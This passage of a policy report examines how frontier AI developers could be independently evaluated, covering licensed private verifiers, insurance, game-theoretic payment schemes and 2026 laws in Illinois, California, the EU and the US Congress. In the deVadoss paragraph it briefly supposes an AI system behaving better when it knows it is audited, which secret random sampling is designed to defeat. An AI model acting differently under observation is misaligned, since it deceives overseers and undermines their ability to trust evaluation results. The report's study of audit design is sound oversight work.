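Free riding could return if contributions were voluntary. Developer A would save $50 million by leaving, and the fund would shrink to $75 million. A and B together supply 64% of the money, so either could influence which tests the fund commissioned by threatening to withdraw. Making the payments compulsory by law would remove that threat, but would not by itself secure access to unreleased models. Koivula and Tlaie accept that funding alone is not enough.

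### Licensed private verifiers

Another group of proposals would have governments set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. These organisations are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the arrangement "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation.

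Supporters think that legislators and agencies know too little about leading AI systems to write good detailed rules, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and could compete to develop better tests. Fathom (2026) stresses that a government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work did not hold up in practice. Fathom would not gain directly from fees for verification, since it is a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, according to its article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

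The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier could then win business by being lenient, much like the rating agencies in the model by Bolton and colleagues. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if officials discover poor work. If a licence is worth $20 million in future profit and officials have a 2% chance of discovering that a verifier overlooked a serious fault, the verifier's expected loss is $400,000, less than a large developer might pay for a favourable verdict.

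The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own capital on the assessment. Suppose an insurer covers losses of up to $500 million, and one system in ten has a fault that raises the chance of such a loss from 1% to 3%. If a $400,000 test lets the developer repair the fault, it saves the insurer an average of $1 million per system tested, so the insurer has good reason to buy the test and to hire a careful evaluator.

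Insurance works less well for the worst risks. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe costs society an average of $100 million a year, but an insurer whose liability is capped at $500 million would pay an average of only $500,000 a year. Koivula and Tlaie also favour lower premiums for companies that undergo credible evaluations. But they warn that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could affect many places at once, and that insurance needs clear liability laws.

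### Paying verifiers to be careful

A government could instead pay verifiers itself, but the payment has to reward the right behaviour. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied such payments using evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread as others copy them.

In their model, verifiers (which they call private regulators) move first. They either invest in good tools and staff or do superficial work that never detects anything. Developers see which kind of verifier they face and then decide how safely to work. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only under a good verifier. An unsafe developer works faster and may beat its competitors to market, but it risks a disaster and has to slow down if a verifier catches it.

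Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying verifiers. A "bounty" pays verifiers only when they catch unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Careful work costs a verifier $360,000 more than superficial work and catches 60% of unsafe developers. The government offers a reward of $1 million per developer and discovers half of the unsafe behaviour that verifiers miss.

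| Payment rule | Careful verifier earns | Superficial verifier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | $640,000 | $1 million |
| Bounty, if developers stay unsafe | $240,000 | $0 |
| Bounty, once developers respond by working safely | −$360,000 | $0 |
| Vigilant payment, with developers that respond | $640,000 | $500,000 |

A flat payment rewards superficial work. A bounty for finding faults makes careful work profitable at first, but developers notice the careful verifier and become safer, which leaves it with no faults to find. Verifiers then stop investing, and developers return to unsafe work. A "vigilant payment" pays a careful verifier even when it finds no faults, so the verifier is paid for deterring unsafe work.

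The vigilant payment makes careful work the better choice when

q × g > k

where q is the chance that the government discovers a missed fault, g is the reward, and k is the extra cost of careful work. In the example, q must be above 36%. For a danger so rare that the government would discover only 1% of missed faults, the reward would have to exceed $36 million per developer. The government therefore needs testers of its own to check the verifiers, and Bova and colleagues likewise conclude that a regulatory market requires strong government monitoring.

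They also find that regulatory markets balance risk and overregulation better than direct government regulation when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. They recommend large rewards only when outsiders could suffer great harm, because such rewards can slow harmless projects. These results are theoretical, and two assumptions favour regulatory markets. Developers can see how good a verifier is before they decide how safely to work, and the baseline model matches developers with verifiers, so it does not cover developers that shop for the most lenient one.

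Governments might raise q by checking verifiers' predictions against what happens after release. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor secretly picks a random sample of a system's real uses before they happen and judges the outcomes afterwards. The system cannot tell which uses are in the sample, so it can't behave better for the audit. The sample also shows whether an evaluator was right to predict, say, a 1% failure rate. The method suits common failures better than rare ones. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including such a failure. deVadoss tested the method only on synthetic data.

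### Laws in Illinois and California

By December 2026, laws and voluntary agreements included parts of these ideas, but almost all of them let the developer choose the evaluator.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What must the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | A summary |
| California SB 813 | In law, audits voluntary | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Criteria for evaluators, but no audit results |
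| California AB 1405 | In law, registration compulsory from 2029 | Developer | Usually the developer | Details of registered auditors |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Developer | Usually the developer | A summary, in some cases |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Nothing that the law can enforce |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developer, among licensed verifiers for the largest | Developer | The developer's safety plan and model reports |

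Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards for leading AI models, Broadband Breakfast reported. The law, SB 315, also imposes some duty to publish. Developers commission the audits themselves, so the auditors are not financially independent of them.

California started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

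SB 813 changed considerably before it passed. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) describes an early version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to set standards and certify AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI, which wrote that the bill had failed, described a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, instead has the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. It need not report its findings about any developer.

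In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit. If an audit reduced the chance of losing a $100 million case from 5% to 4.5%, it would be worth $500,000 to the developer. But the wording refers only to the audit having taken place, so courts will have to decide how much an unfavourable report counts against the company that bought it.

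AB 1405 covers audits that companies need in order to comply with California law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry them out. Auditors will pay an annual fee into a state fund that pays for the registry, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, so the public may never see it.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job at a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. By contrast, company staff who were responsible for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before they can audit it, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

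Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought much of this work forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and open the auditor registry that year. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether IVOs should work inside developers' premises and independently check the developers' safety policies. Those measures would address access far more directly than a registry does.

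California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reported.

### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that it sets out when an independent assessment is required. For models that could pose risks across society, companies that sign must appoint qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or a genuine search finds nobody suitable. The companies report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The supply of evaluators therefore matters legally,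 because a shortage can excuse a developer from outside testing.

The American accord of September 2026 is weaker. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, President Trump said leading technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement to "self-police" AI development. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could find faults that a company's staff had missed, but the company would break no law by ignoring the findings or dismissing the auditor.

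### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create the most extensive American system of compulsory outside evaluation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Duties increase with a developer's size. A developer is "large" if, in the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, according to PolicyRisk. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it, and publish a report before releasing a new model, according to BillTrack50.

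A developer could pass an annual audit of this kind by faithfully following a poor plan. The bill therefore requires very large developers to retain a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, far more than any evaluation in this field or the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

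Very large developers would still hire their own IVO, but the IVO would report to federal officials and could lose its licence. The June discussion draft would also have given verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Such a shield makes it easier to find organisations willing to do the work, but it also removes one of the few ways a careless verifier could lose money.

Fathom supported the bill but wanted officials to be able to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The fall in pollution in Gujarat depended on a regulator with similar powers.

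Trahan's revisions would also let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Technology companies prefer a single national standard so that they don't have to follow different rules in each state. Evaluators could have to repeat similar audits under different state rules, although SB 813 directs California's agency to accept equivalent work where practicable.

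Trahan had not released the full text of her revisions by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
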